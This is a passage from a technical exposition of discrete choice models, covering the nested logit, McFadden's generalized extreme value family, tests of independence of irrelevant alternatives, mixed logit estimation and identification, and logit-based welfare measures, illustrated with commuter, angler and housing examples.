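An analyst can estimate σ along with the other coefficients. McFadden's 1978 paper on housing discusses an equivalent estimate by Steven Lerman, from a study of how households in Washington, D.C., chose neighbourhoods. If a neighbourhood contains N similar homes, each with systematic utility V, the neighbourhood's utility is V + (1 − σ) ln N. Under the logit, where σ is 0, doubling the number of homes would double the odds of choosing the neighbourhood. Lerman estimated the coefficient on ln N to be 0.492, with a standard error of 0.094, so doubling the homes multiplied the odds by only about 1.4. The estimate of σ, about 0.51, is more than five standard errors from both 0 and 1, so households treated homes in the same neighbourhood as similar but not interchangeable.

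Bierlaire gives an example with 2,544 choices of airline itinerary. Passengers could fly non-stop, change planes within one airline, or change to a different airline. With the two one-stop itineraries in a nest, σ is about 0.45, and the log-likelihood rises from −1,635.1 to −1,613.9. Twice the increase is 42.4, a figure that would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time if the logit were correct.

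The nested logit is harder to estimate than the ordinary logit because its log-likelihood can have several peaks, and the search for the maximum may stop at the wrong one. Analysts used to avoid this by fitting an ordinary logit within each nest, calculating the inclusive values, and fitting a second logit to the choice between nests. This two-step method gives consistent estimates, but they are less precise than those from estimating all the parameters together.

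By 1975 McFadden and the transport economist Thomas Domencich had used a nested model, but it defined the inclusive value in a way that McFadden later called unsatisfactory. He credited Moshe Ben-Akiva with the correct definition. Several people then independently derived the model's choice probabilities. Scott Cardell was apparently first, for three options, and more general versions followed from Huw Williams, from Andrew Daly and Stan Zachary, and from Ben-Akiva and Lerman. McFadden singled out Daly and Zachary for proving that the probabilities are consistent with utility maximisation.

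### The generalized extreme value family

In the same 1978 paper, McFadden stated a theorem that covers the logit, the nested logit and many other models. It starts from a function G of positive numbers y_1, …, y_J, one for each option, that meets four conditions:

- G is never negative.
- Multiplying every y by the same number multiplies G by that number.
- G grows without limit if any one of the y's does.
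- The first derivatives of G are never negative, the second derivatives with respect to two different y's are never positive, the third derivatives with respect to three different y's are never negative, and so on, with alternating signs.

Set y_j = exp(V_j) and write G_i for the derivative of G with respect to y_i. Then the probabilities

P_i = y_i G_i(y) / G(y)

come from a random-utility model, and the expected utility of the best option is ln G(y) + 0.577.

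The proof gives the shocks the joint distribution exp(−G(exp(−ε_1), …, exp(−ε_J))). The alternating signs ensure that no combination of shocks has a negative probability. By the second condition, the probability that every option has a utility of at most u is

exp(−G(exp(V_1 − u), …, exp(V_J − u))) = exp(−exp(−u) · G(y)).

The best option's utility therefore follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln G(y), just as it was shifted by the log-sum in the logit. The probability density for option i being the best with a utility of exactly u is

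exp(−u) · y_i G_i(y) · exp(−exp(−u) · G(y)).

Integrating over u, with the substitution that solved the logit integral, gives y_i G_i(y)/G(y).

The simplest choice is G = Σ y_j. All its first derivatives are 1, and the formula reduces to the conditional logit. For the nested logit, let S_m be the sum of y_j^(1/(1−σ)) over the options in nest m, and let G = Σ S_m^(1−σ). Differentiating gives

P_i = [y_i^(1/(1−σ)) / S_m] × [S_m^(1−σ) / G].

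The first factor is the probability of option i within its nest and the second is the probability of the nest.

The conditions on G also rule out a negative σ. With a negative σ, the second derivative for two options in the same nest is positive, which breaks the fourth condition. Suppose σ is −0.5 and the train has a systematic utility of 3, while each bus has zero. The red bus gets 4.7 per cent of commuters when it competes with the train alone and 6.2 per cent after the blue bus arrives, which violates regularity. The two-step method can still produce a negative estimate, and an analyst who gets one should suspect the nests or the variables.

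### Testing for constant odds

By the early 1980s most analysts understood what IIA implied but still assumed it. In *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (1981, published in *Econometrica* in 1984), Hausman and McFadden proposed a way to test it with existing logit programs. The analyst fits the model to everyone, then drops one option and the people who chose it, and refits the model. If IIA holds, both sets of estimates converge to the same values.

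Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, explains the idea with the 1992 American presidential election. Suppose people first decide whether to vote for Ross Perot, and those who decide against him then choose between Bill Clinton and George Bush. A logit fitted only to people who did not vote for Perot converges to the right coefficients for Clinton against Bush, while one fitted to all three candidates converges to the wrong ones. The error can therefore be detected by comparing the two sets of estimates.

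With a single coefficient, the test statistic is

T = (b_A − b_C)² / (s_A² − s_C²),

where b_C and s_C are the estimate and standard error from the full choice set and b_A and s_A are those from the smaller one. The denominator is the variance of the gap between the estimates. It is a simple difference because the full data give the most precise estimate possible when the logit is correct. Suppose the coefficient on minutes is −0.050 with a standard error of 0.008 for all modes, and −0.030 with a standard error of 0.010 without the train. T is then 11.1, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84. With several coefficients, matrices of variances and covariances replace the squared standard errors, and the threshold depends on how many coefficients the analyst compares.

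Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households that owned an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or neither. When they dropped the households without a dryer, the coefficient on purchase price stayed the same but the one on running costs almost tripled. In the full model, households seemed to discount future running costs at about 120 per cent a year, which the researchers thought was clearly too high. The smaller model gave about 40 per cent, in line with other studies of appliances. T was 20.9, above the 1 per cent threshold of 16.8 for six coefficients.

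They warned that such a rejection may mean that IIA is false, that the analyst has chosen or measured the variables badly, or both. Their data recorded which dryers people owned in 1975, and they assumed that costs that year matched what the owners had expected when they bought the dryers.

The test can also miss a failure of IIA. Suppose the only data are the shares from a town where half the commuters take the train and a quarter take each bus. A logit with only a constant for each option fits these shares perfectly. Dropping the blue bus and its passengers from the data leaves two train passengers for every one on the red bus, the same odds as before, so T is zero. But if the town withdrew the blue bus, its passengers would move to the red one and the odds would become even. Dropping an option from the data shows the effect of withdrawing it only if IIA holds. The test gets its power from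 differences in attributes, such as fares and times that vary from one commuter to the next.

### How reliable is the test?

In Hausman and McFadden's own calculations, with samples of 1,000, one version of their test rejected a correct logit at almost exactly the intended rate. It detected a false logit about as often as a test that used the correct nested logit.

Later simulations were less encouraging. *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Fry and Harris) compared six tests and found that most of the tests that drop options did very poorly on both counts in small samples. *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model* (Cheng and Long, 2007) simulated the three most widely discussed tests. Statistical Horizons concludes from this work that the Hausman-McFadden test and its main rival, by Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao, perform rather poorly even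 in large samples.

Part of the trouble may lie in the denominator of T. It is an estimated difference between two variances, which can be negative, and T is then negative too. Hausman and McFadden occasionally saw this happen and suggested another estimate of the variances, which in their applications always turned a negative T into a small positive one. *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011) attributes negative values to an improper variance matrix, which can lead to wrong conclusions even when T is positive. With the correct variance, T behaves much as the theory predicts, even in small samples. Some of the test's poor reputation may therefore come from the way analysts have calculated it.

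The alternative is to fit a nested logit and test whether σ is zero. Hausman and McFadden tried three versions of this test on the dryer data, and all three rejected the logit. In their simulations, the likelihood ratio version, which Bierlaire used for the airline itineraries, falsely rejected the logit at close to the intended rate, while another version exceeded that rate by 15 to 25 per cent. A precise estimate of σ is also more useful than a rejection alone, because it measures how much the odds will change when an option is added or removed. But fitting a nested logit requires the analyst to decide which options belong together.

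### Who chooses the nests?

Ten options can be grouped in almost 116,000 ways, even without nests inside other nests, and economic theory seldom determines which is right, so much is left to the researcher's judgement. In two housing studies from the 1970s, Lerman grouped homes by neighbourhood, while John Quigley, who studied Pittsburgh, grouped them by type of dwelling and treated location as the choice within each group. A new block of flats mainly takes residents from other homes nearby under Lerman's nests, but from flats elsewhere in the city under Quigley's.

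An analyst can sometimes detect a bad grouping. If the options in a nest share no unobserved factors, the estimated σ should be close to zero, and the model reduces to the logit. The analyst can also fit several sets of nests and compare their log-likelihoods. But an analyst cannot tell from a σ of zero in one nest which other options are similar, and the best of many groupings will fit well partly by chance. It is safer to choose the nests using part of the data and test them on the rest.

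Some options belong in two nests. A commuter who drives to a railway station faces traffic jams like other drivers and crowded carriages like other train passengers. The standard nested logit allows each option in only one nest, but McFadden's 1978 version of G allows nests to overlap and gives each its own σ. This adds parameters, and the analyst still has to list the nests.

Random taste coefficients can remove the need to list which alternatives are similar. McFadden's example in the 1976 survey was a choice between a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. If some people like animals and others like machines, those who prefer the pony to the first bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the second as well. The model does not need to be told that the bicycles form a group, because they have nearly the same attributes and each person therefore values them nearly equally.

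## Differences in taste across people: the mixed logit

To predict how a population will divide between ponies and bicycles, an analyst has to know how many people like animals, how many like machines, and how strongly. The mixed logit is a model for estimating the distribution of these tastes. It gives each person a conditional logit with her own coefficients and averages the choice probabilities over the population.

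### Four ways to differ

Commuters who face the same times and fares may choose differently because of traits the analyst has recorded. If fares matter less to richer people, the analyst can divide the fare by income, much as Train divided the cost of each trip by the wage in the BART study. The result is another attribute, so the model is still a conditional logit.

Tastes also vary for reasons that surveys do not record. Two clerks with the same wage and the same kind of household may differ in how much they dislike waiting in the rain. The analyst can treat each person's coefficients as a random draw from a population distribution, often assumed to be normal, and estimate that distribution. Or she can assume a small number of latent classes, groups whose members have the same coefficients. She does not know who belongs to which class, so she estimates the size of each class along with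 its coefficients.

People may also differ in the scale of their shocks. As with the two cities in the earlier example, we cannot tell from choice data whether one person's tastes are twice as strong as another's or her shocks are half as large.

But a difference in scale multiplies all of a person's coefficients by the same number, so it cannot explain why some people would pay more than others to save time. Suppose a minute of travel lowers Ann's utility by 0.04 and Carla's by 0.08, and spending a dollar lowers each woman's utility by 0.2. Ann would pay $12 to save an hour and Carla $24, so their tastes must differ. Boeri, Doherty and colleagues (2011), in *Accommodating for taste and variance heterogeneity*, allow both taste and scale to differ, and estimate tastes directly as amounts of money, which do not depend on scale.

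Latent classes are equally hard to tell from tastes that vary smoothly. For any sample, some distribution with a finite number of points fits at least as well as the best continuous one. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (Li, Zhang and Bing, 2026) traces this property of mixture models to a 1983 paper by Bruce Lindsay. If an analyst reports four classes of commuter, the classes are therefore a convenient summary and may not correspond to four distinct kinds of people.

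### Two kinds of angler

Suppose anglers choose between lake A, which has a campground, and lake B, which does not. Half of them like campgrounds and have systematic utilities of 2 for A and 0 for B. The other half want quiet and have utilities of 0 for A and 2 for B. Then a third lake, A′, opens with a campground just like the one at A. The utilities for (A, A′, B) are now (2, 2, 0) for the first half and (0, 0, 2) for the second.

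| Share of anglers choosing B | Like campgrounds | Want quiet | All anglers | One logit for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 11.9% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| A, A′ and B | 6.3% | 78.7% | 42.5% | 33.3% |

IIA holds within each group. Anglers who like campgrounds choose A over B at odds of 7.4 to 1 whether or not A′ is open, and those who want quiet choose B over A at the same odds. In the whole population, the odds of A to B fall from even to 0.68 to 1 when A′ opens. Most of B's visitors want quiet and few of them move to A′, so B loses 15 per cent of its visitors while A loses 43 per cent. If the tastes had a strength of 5 instead of 2, B would keep 49.5 per cent of all anglers, close to the intuitive answer for the red and blue buses.

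The general formula replaces the two groups with any distribution of coefficients. If g(β) is its density, the choice probability is

P(i | C) = ∫ [exp(x_i'β) / Σ exp(x_j'β)] g(β) dβ.

With latent classes, the integral becomes a sum over classes, weighted by class size. The example has one attribute, which equals 1 if a lake has a campground and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient is 2 for half the anglers and −2 for the other half.

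Unmodelled differences in taste end up in the shocks, so a mixed logit can also be read as a logit with correlated shocks. An angler who likes campgrounds more than average has a positive shock for both A and A′. An analyst can approximate the correlations of a nested logit by giving each nest a constant that varies from person to person.

An average of models that satisfy regularity satisfies it too, so a mixed logit cannot reproduce the decoy effect.

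### One logit for a mixed population

If an analyst ignores the two groups and fits a single campground coefficient, the estimate depends on which lakes were open. With data from A and B only, it is zero, which is the average taste. With data from all three lakes, it is −0.39, as if anglers mildly disliked campgrounds. If A′ then closes, the model fitted to all three lakes predicts that 60 per cent of anglers will go to B, but only 50 per cent will.

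Pooling the two periods does not help. Maximum likelihood makes the predicted total of trips to lakes with campgrounds equal the observed total, and with equal numbers of anglers in each period the estimate is −0.19. The fitted model predicts that B gets 55 per cent of trips when two lakes are open and 38 per cent when all three are, both about 5 points off.

Differences in taste can also make people look less responsive than they are. Suppose every commuter loses 0.1 units of utility for each extra minute on the bus, but half lean towards the car by 2 units and half towards the bus by 2. When travel times are nearly equal, few people in either group are close to switching. A single logit fitted to everyone then gives a time coefficient of about −0.042, less than half the true size. The fare coefficient shrinks by the same proportion, so the ratio of the two, which is the estimated value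 of time, is still right.

The ordinary logit, which ignores differences in taste, sometimes still estimates the average coefficients well. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) simulated a population in which half the people had coefficients of 2 and 0 on two attributes and the other half had 0 and 2. The ordinary logit gave estimates close to the averages of 1 and 1. But an analyst who knows only the averages cannot tell who will switch when a new option appears.

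The same issue arises in training language models, where developers often fit one logit to many people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Li and colleagues cite studies that found systematic disagreement among the raters, and recent theory showing that a single fitted model can then misrepresent the population's preferences. With only pairwise comparisons, the anglers above would look indifferent to campgrounds. *MixDPO* (2026) applies a mixed logit to such comparisons.

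### What repeated choices add

If each angler chooses once between A and B, half go to each lake, as they would if nobody cared about campgrounds. Observing a second choice from each angler distinguishes the two cases, as it did for the commuters observed on two mornings. An angler with stable tastes picks the same lake both times with probability 0.881² + 0.119², or 0.79, compared with 0.50 if nobody cared about campgrounds.

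An angler's first choice also helps predict her next one. By Bayes' rule, an angler who has chosen B once wants quiet with probability 0.88. If A′ then opens, she will choose B with probability 0.70, compared with 0.43 for an angler whose past choices are unknown.

To use this information, the analyst has to keep each person's choices together. If P_nt(β) is the logit probability of the choice that person n made on occasion t, the probability of all her choices is

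∫ [Π P_nt(β)] g(β) dβ,

where the product runs over her choices. She has the same β throughout, so the product goes inside the integral. Putting it outside would amount to drawing new tastes for every trip, and the model could no longer explain why the same angler keeps returning to the same kind of lake.

Data with one choice per person can provide evidence of varied tastes when there are at least three options, because the taste distribution then affects substitution, but the evidence can be weak. McFadden and Train devised a test for varied tastes that requires only an ordinary logit. For each attribute that people might value differently, the analyst takes the average over the choice set, weighted by the fitted choice probabilities, and calculates half the squared difference between each option's value and that average. She then adds the result to the logit as a new variable and tests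 whether its coefficient is zero. Varied tastes give extra customers to options with extreme attributes, because these options attract the people who care most about those attributes.

In simulations with 1,000 people who each chose once among three options, the test at the 5 per cent level detected two groups with opposite tastes only 40 per cent of the time. In a milder case, where one coefficient was −0.5 for half the people and 1.5 for the rest, it detected the difference 8 per cent of the time, barely above the 5 per cent expected by chance. McFadden and Train concluded that this second pattern is hard to distinguish from additional Gumbel noise.

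Habit can look like taste, even in data on repeated choices. An angler may return to lake B because she wants quiet, or because she went there last year and now knows where the fish are. Economists have worked on separating the two since at least the early 1980s. Changes in prices or attributes between choices help, because an angler with stable tastes and no habits should respond to current conditions in the same way whatever she chose last year.

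### From Quandt to the anglers

Economists modelled random tastes well before they could estimate them easily. Richard Quandt let travellers' tastes vary in a model from the 1960s, as did Hausman and Wise in their 1978 probit. McFadden and Train credit the mixed logit to two 1980 papers, one by Boyd and Mellman and the other by Cardell and Dunbar. Both papers studied car demand using market shares instead of individual choices. The model spread in the 1990s, when faster computers made it practical to approximate the integral by simulation.

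*Recreation Demand Models with Taste Differences over People* (Train 1998), one of the best-known early applications, modelled anglers' choices of fishing sites and allowed each angler's tastes to carry over from one trip to the next. Some anglers use campgrounds to stay overnight, and others avoid the noise and crowds. *Individual-Level Parameters* (Train 2003) reports that the campground coefficient had an estimated mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655. With a normal distribution, this means that 53 per cent of anglers liked having a campground at the site and 47 per cent disliked it.

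The spread in tastes matters far more here than the mean. For an angler with average tastes, a campground raises the odds of choosing a site by 12 per cent. For an angler one standard deviation above the mean, it multiplies the odds by nearly six, and for an angler one standard deviation below, it divides them by almost five. An analyst who saw only the average would conclude that campgrounds hardly matter and might recommend building one at every site, which would leave no suitable site for the 47 per cent of anglers who prefer sites without one.

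The extra detail does not always change the conclusions. Jennifer Murdock, in a paper in Shaw's (1999) collection *Benefits and Costs of Resources Policies Affecting Public and Private Land*, notes that Train's estimates of anglers' gains and losses were not significantly different from those of a conditional logit. In her own data on Montana anglers, the mixed logit fitted clearly better. When she divided the rivers into 182 short stretches instead of 53 longer ones, the mixed logit's estimates of the value of sites changed substantially, while the conditional logit's stayed similar. The two models differ most when the options are close substitutes, as neighbouring short stretches are.

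### Estimation by simulation

The integral in the mixed logit usually has no closed form, so the analyst approximates it with random draws. Suppose one coefficient is normally distributed with unknown mean b and standard deviation s. Maximum simulated likelihood estimates b and s as follows.

1. Draw a few hundred standard normal numbers z for each person and store them.
2. Pick trial values for b and s. Each z then gives a possible coefficient, b + sz.
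3. For each possible coefficient, calculate the logit probabilities of the choices the person made and multiply them together.
4. Average these products over the draws. The average is the simulated probability of that person's choices.
5. Take its logarithm and add up the results for everybody.
6. Change b and s and repeat from step 2 until the total stops rising.

The computer uses the same stored draws at every step. New draws each time would change the total at random, making it impossible to tell whether a change in b had improved it.

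The average in step 4 is an unbiased estimate of the choice probability, but its logarithm is too low on average. Suppose a choice has a true probability of 0.4, because half the possible coefficients give 0.2 and the other half 0.6. With one draw per person, the logarithm averages −1.06 instead of −0.92. The gap shrinks as the number of draws rises. In theory, the number of draws per person has to grow faster than the square root of the number of people for the error to become negligible, and McFadden and Train warn that in practice it may need to be considerably larger. Draws spread evenly over the distribution, such as Halton sequences, do better than independent ones.

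McFadden and Train illustrate the method with a survey in which 4,654 people each chose among six hypothetical vehicles that ran on petrol, methanol, natural gas or electricity. Preferences for non-electric vehicles varied between people with an estimated standard deviation of 2.46. The standard error of that estimate was 1.03 with 50 draws and 0.72 with 250. Even with 250 draws, the usual formula gave standard errors 10 to 20 per cent too small.

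Estimating a mixed logit used to be slow. Murdock's model of 750 trips by 199 anglers to the 182 stretches of river used 500 draws and took five days to estimate on a 450-megahertz computer. She could not shorten the work by using a sample of the sites, because McFadden's proof for that method relies on IIA.

Hierarchical Bayes is the main alternative. It treats each person's coefficients as unknowns, along with their mean and spread in the population. For each person, the computer proposes new coefficients and calculates how well they fit both that person's choices and the current population distribution. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse fit. It then draws a new mean and spread that are plausible given everyone's current coefficients, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the accumulated values show which coefficients are plausible and how uncertain they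 are. The method doesn't require searching for a maximum, and it also gives estimates for each person.

Sampling of this kind is too slow for some modern datasets. Variational inference instead searches for the simple distribution closest to the posterior distribution. Schmidt (2026), in *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation*, found in simulations that variational inference predicted slightly less well than sampling but took far less time. Sampling was not feasible on supermarket data covering many kinds of product. On these data, variational inference with a model that describes shoppers and products by a few hidden factors was faster than a mixed logit and predicted better. *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice* (2026) develops variational inference for mixed logits with many normally distributed coefficients.

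### How flexible is a mixed logit?

McFadden and Train proved that mixed logits can approximate almost any random-utility model as closely as desired. Their theorem covers choice sets with a limited number of distinct options whose attributes lie in a bounded range. Utility must be a continuous function of the attributes and of everything unobserved, and ties must have zero probability. Under these conditions, for any margin of error, some mixed logit gives choice probabilities within that margin of the original model's for every type of person and every choice set.

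The proof first approximates each person's utility with a polynomial in the attributes, with terms such as minutes, dollars, minutes squared and minutes times dollars. The coefficients vary from person to person. The proof then adds independent Gumbel shocks to the utilities, small enough that they rarely change which option is best. Given the coefficients, each choice follows a logit, so averaging over people gives a mixed logit.

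McFadden and Train point out that small normal shocks would also have worked, though the computation would be harder. The theorem therefore does not support the assumption that real shocks are Gumbel. The coefficients now account for nearly all the unobserved variation, and the logit is just a convenient way to smooth the result.

McFadden and Train also note that the theorem does not determine how many terms the polynomial needs, and that the coefficients of a good approximation may be impossible to estimate. But they expect simple versions to be flexible enough in practice, and cite simulations in which models with a few latent classes captured quite complex patterns.

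Many applied models contain only a few attributes and no squares or products of them. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2026; circulated from 2022) shows that, for a fixed list of options, such a model with random coefficients can approximate every random-utility model across choice sets if and only if the options' attribute vectors are affinely independent. That is, no option's vector is a weighted average of the others', where the weights sum to one and may be negative. With J options, the model needs at least J − 1 attributes with random coefficients, and that many are normally enough.

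Suppose commuters choose between a car trip of 20 minutes, a tram ride of 30 and a bus ride of 45, with minutes as the only attribute. Each mode may have its own constant, which is the same for everybody. Half the commuters rank the modes tram, car, bus, and the other half rank them in reverse. Only the first group prefers the tram to the faster car, so it must mind extra minutes less than the second group does. But only the first group prefers the car to the slower bus, so it must also mind extra minutes more. No distribution of the time coefficient can satisfy both conditions. Adding minutes squared with its own random coefficient solves the problem, as does letting the constants vary between people.

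The restriction can lead a shop to drop the wrong product. In the same paper's analysis of DVD sales data, with four options and two attributes, a mixed logit without extra terms cannot closely approximate half of the 24 possible rankings. In particular, it cannot predict much switching between products 1 and 3, or between product 2 and buying nothing. Suppose a shop has to drop product 1 or product 2. A quarter of its customers like product 1 best and would switch to product 3, which earns the shop more. Another quarter like product 2 best and would otherwise buy nothing. The shop should drop product 1, but relying on the fitted model may lead it to drop product 2.

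Sales from a single choice set would not reveal this error, because constants alone can reproduce any set of shares. The error appears only when a product enters or leaves the set.

### Recovering the distribution of tastes

Even a sufficiently flexible model is of limited use if several taste distributions would produce the same choices. In 2012 Jeremy Fox, Kyoo il Kim, Stephen Ryan and Patrick Bajari proved that under the logit only one taste distribution can produce a given pattern of choices, provided that the attributes vary continuously. The range of variation can be small, and the analyst does not have to assume the distribution's shape.

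A choice between two options shows how this is possible. Suppose one option leads by c + βx, where c is the same for everybody, x is the difference in some attribute, and β varies. Its share is the average of F(c + βx), where F is now the logistic distribution. At x = 0, the slope of the share is F′(c) times the average of β, and its second derivative is F″(c) times the average of β². The slope therefore gives the mean taste, and the curvature and the mean together give the spread. Higher derivatives give averages of higher powers, and all these averages together determine the distribution unless its tails are very heavy. If c is zero, F″(c) is zero too, so the curvature is zero whatever the spread. This is why a choice between two evenly matched lakes did not reveal the anglers' tastes.

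The proof treats the choice probabilities as known exactly. In a real sample, the third or fourth derivative of a share is very hard to measure, so different taste distributions may fit almost equally well. The proof also assumes that the logit formula holds for each person. If the shocks are not Gumbel, the analyst will partly mistake the shape of their distribution for differences in taste.

The same four economists had proposed a simple estimator in 2011, in which the analyst lists many possible values of the coefficients in advance and estimates only what share of people has each value. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Random Coefficients Model* (2019) modifies this method and applies it to 3,593 business travellers choosing between plane, train and car. The average coefficient on travel time was about the same as the −0.0168 from a mixed logit with a normal distribution. This is reassuring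 for average behaviour, but it does not show that the normal curve describes people far from the average.

A fixed list becomes unwieldy with many attributes, since ten values for each of six coefficients make a million combinations. For choices between two options, Li and colleagues let the points on the list move. Their algorithm starts from random points, shifts them all in the direction that improves the fit, recalculates the share of people at each, and repeats. They proved that with enough points it approaches the best possible fit instead of getting stuck at a lower peak. They must limit the size of the coefficients, because otherwise the likelihood may keep rising as some of them go to infinity. For a fixed limit that contains the true tastes, the average squared error in the choice probabilities is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations. This result mainly guarantees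 accuracy in predicting choices, which is easier than recovering the tastes behind them.

### When the assumed shape is wrong

Most analysts still assume a normal distribution, which always gives some people tastes of the opposite sign. This is reasonable for tastes about campgrounds but not about prices. If the price coefficient has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the model implies that 9 per cent of people prefer to pay more. In the vehicle survey that McFadden and Train discuss, the coefficient on luggage space had a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 6.0, implying that 39 per cent of people would want less of it at the same price and size. McFadden and Train thought such large spreads partly reflected similarities between vehicles that the other variables had missed.

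An analyst can keep coefficients from taking the wrong sign by assuming a distribution that lies entirely on one side of zero, such as the lognormal. But the lognormal's long tail implies that a few people care enormously about price. At the 1999 meeting where Murdock presented her paper, Train suggested distributions with limits at both ends.

The wrong shape can also spoil predictions. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, studied real choices, with a median of 23 per person. The log-likelihood was 986 points higher for a mixed logit than for a single logit, which is normally overwhelming evidence for the mixed logit. But for people left out of the estimation, the mixed logit gave the option they chose an average probability of 0.739, compared with 0.778 for the single logit.

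Their explanation starts from the two ways of placing the product in the likelihood. A model fitted to whole sequences of choices improves its fit mostly by explaining why each person's choices resemble one another. In two datasets and fourteen mixed models, this accounted for more than 90 per cent of the improvement in fit, but it does not help predict a single choice by a stranger. It can even do harm, because real people are rarely as consistent as stable tastes of the assumed form would make them, or are consistent in a different way. The estimation can match their consistency only by adjusting the spread of tastes, and may therefore exaggerate how much people differ.

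The harm to prediction grew with the number of choices per person. When Hess and van Cranenburgh shortened the sequences, the mixed logit predicted single choices better than the single logit until the sequences reached somewhere between ten and fifteen choices. In the second dataset, a survey with five choices per person, all the mixed models were better at predicting the choices of people whose data had not been used to fit them, but only 2 to 8 per cent of the improvement in fit carried over to these predictions.

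Klaiber and von Haefen (2016) found a similar problem in models of recreation, where random coefficients improved the fit but often made trip predictions less accurate, even within the sample. Maximum likelihood makes a conditional logit with a full set of constants match the observed shares, but a mixed logit need not match them.

Mixed models have an advantage when the analyst can use a person's earlier choices to predict her next one, and in Hess and van Cranenburgh's data this advantage grew with each choice observed. An online shop can do this with its customers' past orders, but a transport planner forecasting how strangers will use a new line usually cannot. The planner should check how well the model predicts single choices before trusting its superior fit. The check requires only calculating the likelihood once more, with the product over choices outside the integral over tastes.

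## From individual choices to market totals and welfare

A transport planner cannot know what each commuter will do, but deciding how many trams to run requires only the total number of passengers, which is much easier to predict. Planners can predict these totals with the logit formula and also use it to estimate how much worse off, in dollars, a toll or fare rise leaves commuters, though the conditions for that estimate do not always hold.

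### Why totals are predictable

In the earlier example, car, tram and bus have systematic utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and each commuter drives with probability 0.665. If N such commuters choose independently, the share who drive has an expected value of 0.665 and a standard deviation of

√(0.665 × 0.335 / N).

For 100 commuters, the standard deviation of the share who drive is 4.7 percentage points, so the number of drivers will be between about 57 and 76 in 95 per cent of such groups. For 1,000,000 commuters, the standard deviation is 0.047 points, and the number of drivers will usually be within about 900 of 665,200.

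Even if the commuters' probabilities differ, the share converges to their average, usually with less error than if every commuter had that average probability. For example, among 50 anglers who like campgrounds and 50 who want quiet, the share choosing lake B has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. For 100 anglers who are each equally likely to choose either lake, it is 5 points. The mixed group's share varies less because strong tastes make individual choices easier to predict.

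The assumption that people's random utilities are independent of one another matters more. If rain adds 0.5 to everybody's utility from driving and dry weather subtracts 0.5, the share of drivers is 77 per cent on wet days and 55 per cent on dry ones. The gap is the same for a million commuters as for a hundred. An analyst who knows the weather can include it in V, but one who doesn't and still assumes independence will badly underestimate the uncertainty of a forecast for a single day.

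### The derivative of expected utility

Let W(V) be the expected utility of the best option,

W(V) = E[max (V_j + ε_j)],

which under the logit is the log-sum plus 0.577. The Williams-Daly-Zachary theorem, named after three of the transport researchers who worked on the nested logit in the 1970s, states that the derivatives of W are the choice probabilities:

∂W/∂V_i = P_i.

In *The role of entropy in the logit model*, Galichon (2026) gives a short argument that a small increase in V_car raises average utility by P_car per unit of increase. Suppose a better road raises V_car by a small amount δ. People who already drive gain exactly δ. People who switch to the car gain less than δ, because they preferred another mode before the improvement, and nobody else gains. The average gain therefore lies between δ times the old share of drivers, P_car, and δ times the new share. As δ shrinks, the new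 share approaches the old one, provided that ties have zero probability, so the average gain per unit of δ approaches P_car.

With δ at 0.1, the share of drivers rises from 0.665 to 0.687, so the average gain must be between 0.0665 and 0.0687. The log-sum rises by 0.0676, which is within that range.

The argument does not use the Gumbel distribution. Sørensen and Fosgerau (2021), in *How McFadden Met Rockafellar and Learned to Do More With Less*, prove a general version with no restrictions on the joint distribution of the shocks. McFadden's formula for the generalized extreme value family is another instance, since the probabilities y_i G_i/G are the derivatives of ln G.

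The order of differentiation does not matter, so differentiating a second time gives the restriction ∂P_i/∂V_j = ∂P_j/∂V_i on demand. A slight improvement to the tram draws as many people from cars as an equal improvement to the car would draw from the tram. Under the logit, both derivatives equal −P_i P_j, which is −0.163 per unit of utility in the example.

### What a price rise costs

Measuring welfare from demand is a much older idea than the logit. McFadden (2017), in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*, traces it to Jules Dupuit's 1844 study of bridge tolls. Dupuit saw that if an extra franc is always worth the same to people, the area beside the demand curve between two tolls measures how much better off they are at the lower one. Small and Rosen (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, worked out the corresponding tools for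 consumers who pick one option from a list.

Suppose a dollar is worth 0.5 units of utility and the price of driving rises by $1. V_car falls from 2 to 1.5, and the share of drivers falls from 0.665 to 0.547. By the theorem, the first cent of the increase costs the average commuter 0.665 cents, because that is the share of people who pay it. The last cent costs her 0.547 cents. Adding up all the cents in between gives the change in the log-sum, divided by the value of a dollar:

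(2.408 − 2.104) / 0.5 = $0.61.

This is also the average compensating variation, the payment that would make each commuter as well off after the change as before. According to *Consumers' welfare and compensating variation* (Delle Site, de Palma and Kilani, 2021), McFadden proved in 1999 that the two are equal. Transport planners had been using an approximation since the 1960s, the "rule of a half", which multiplies the price change by the average of the old and new shares. In this example, the rule also gives $0.61.

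### When a population acts like one consumer

In random utility theory, the representative consumer is a device for summarising a varied population. This is a more modest role than in older demand theory, and such a consumer exists only under certain conditions.

The main one is that total demand must depend on total income and not on who has it. This holds if utility is linear in income. Write V_j = α(y − p_j) + q_j, where y is income, p_j the price of option j, q_j its quality and α the value of a dollar. The term αy is the same for every option, so it cancels when a commuter compares them. Measured in dollars, her expected utility is

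y + (1/α) ln Σ exp(q_j − αp_j),

plus a constant. For N commuters, total income replaces y and the second term is multiplied by N. If the price of option j rises slightly, this sum falls by N P_j per dollar, which is exactly the number of people who choose j. A single consumer with this utility and the population's total income would therefore buy what the whole population buys.

Now suppose that utility depends on the logarithm of the money left over, so that a dollar matters more to the poor:

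V_j = 5 ln(y − p_j) + q_j.

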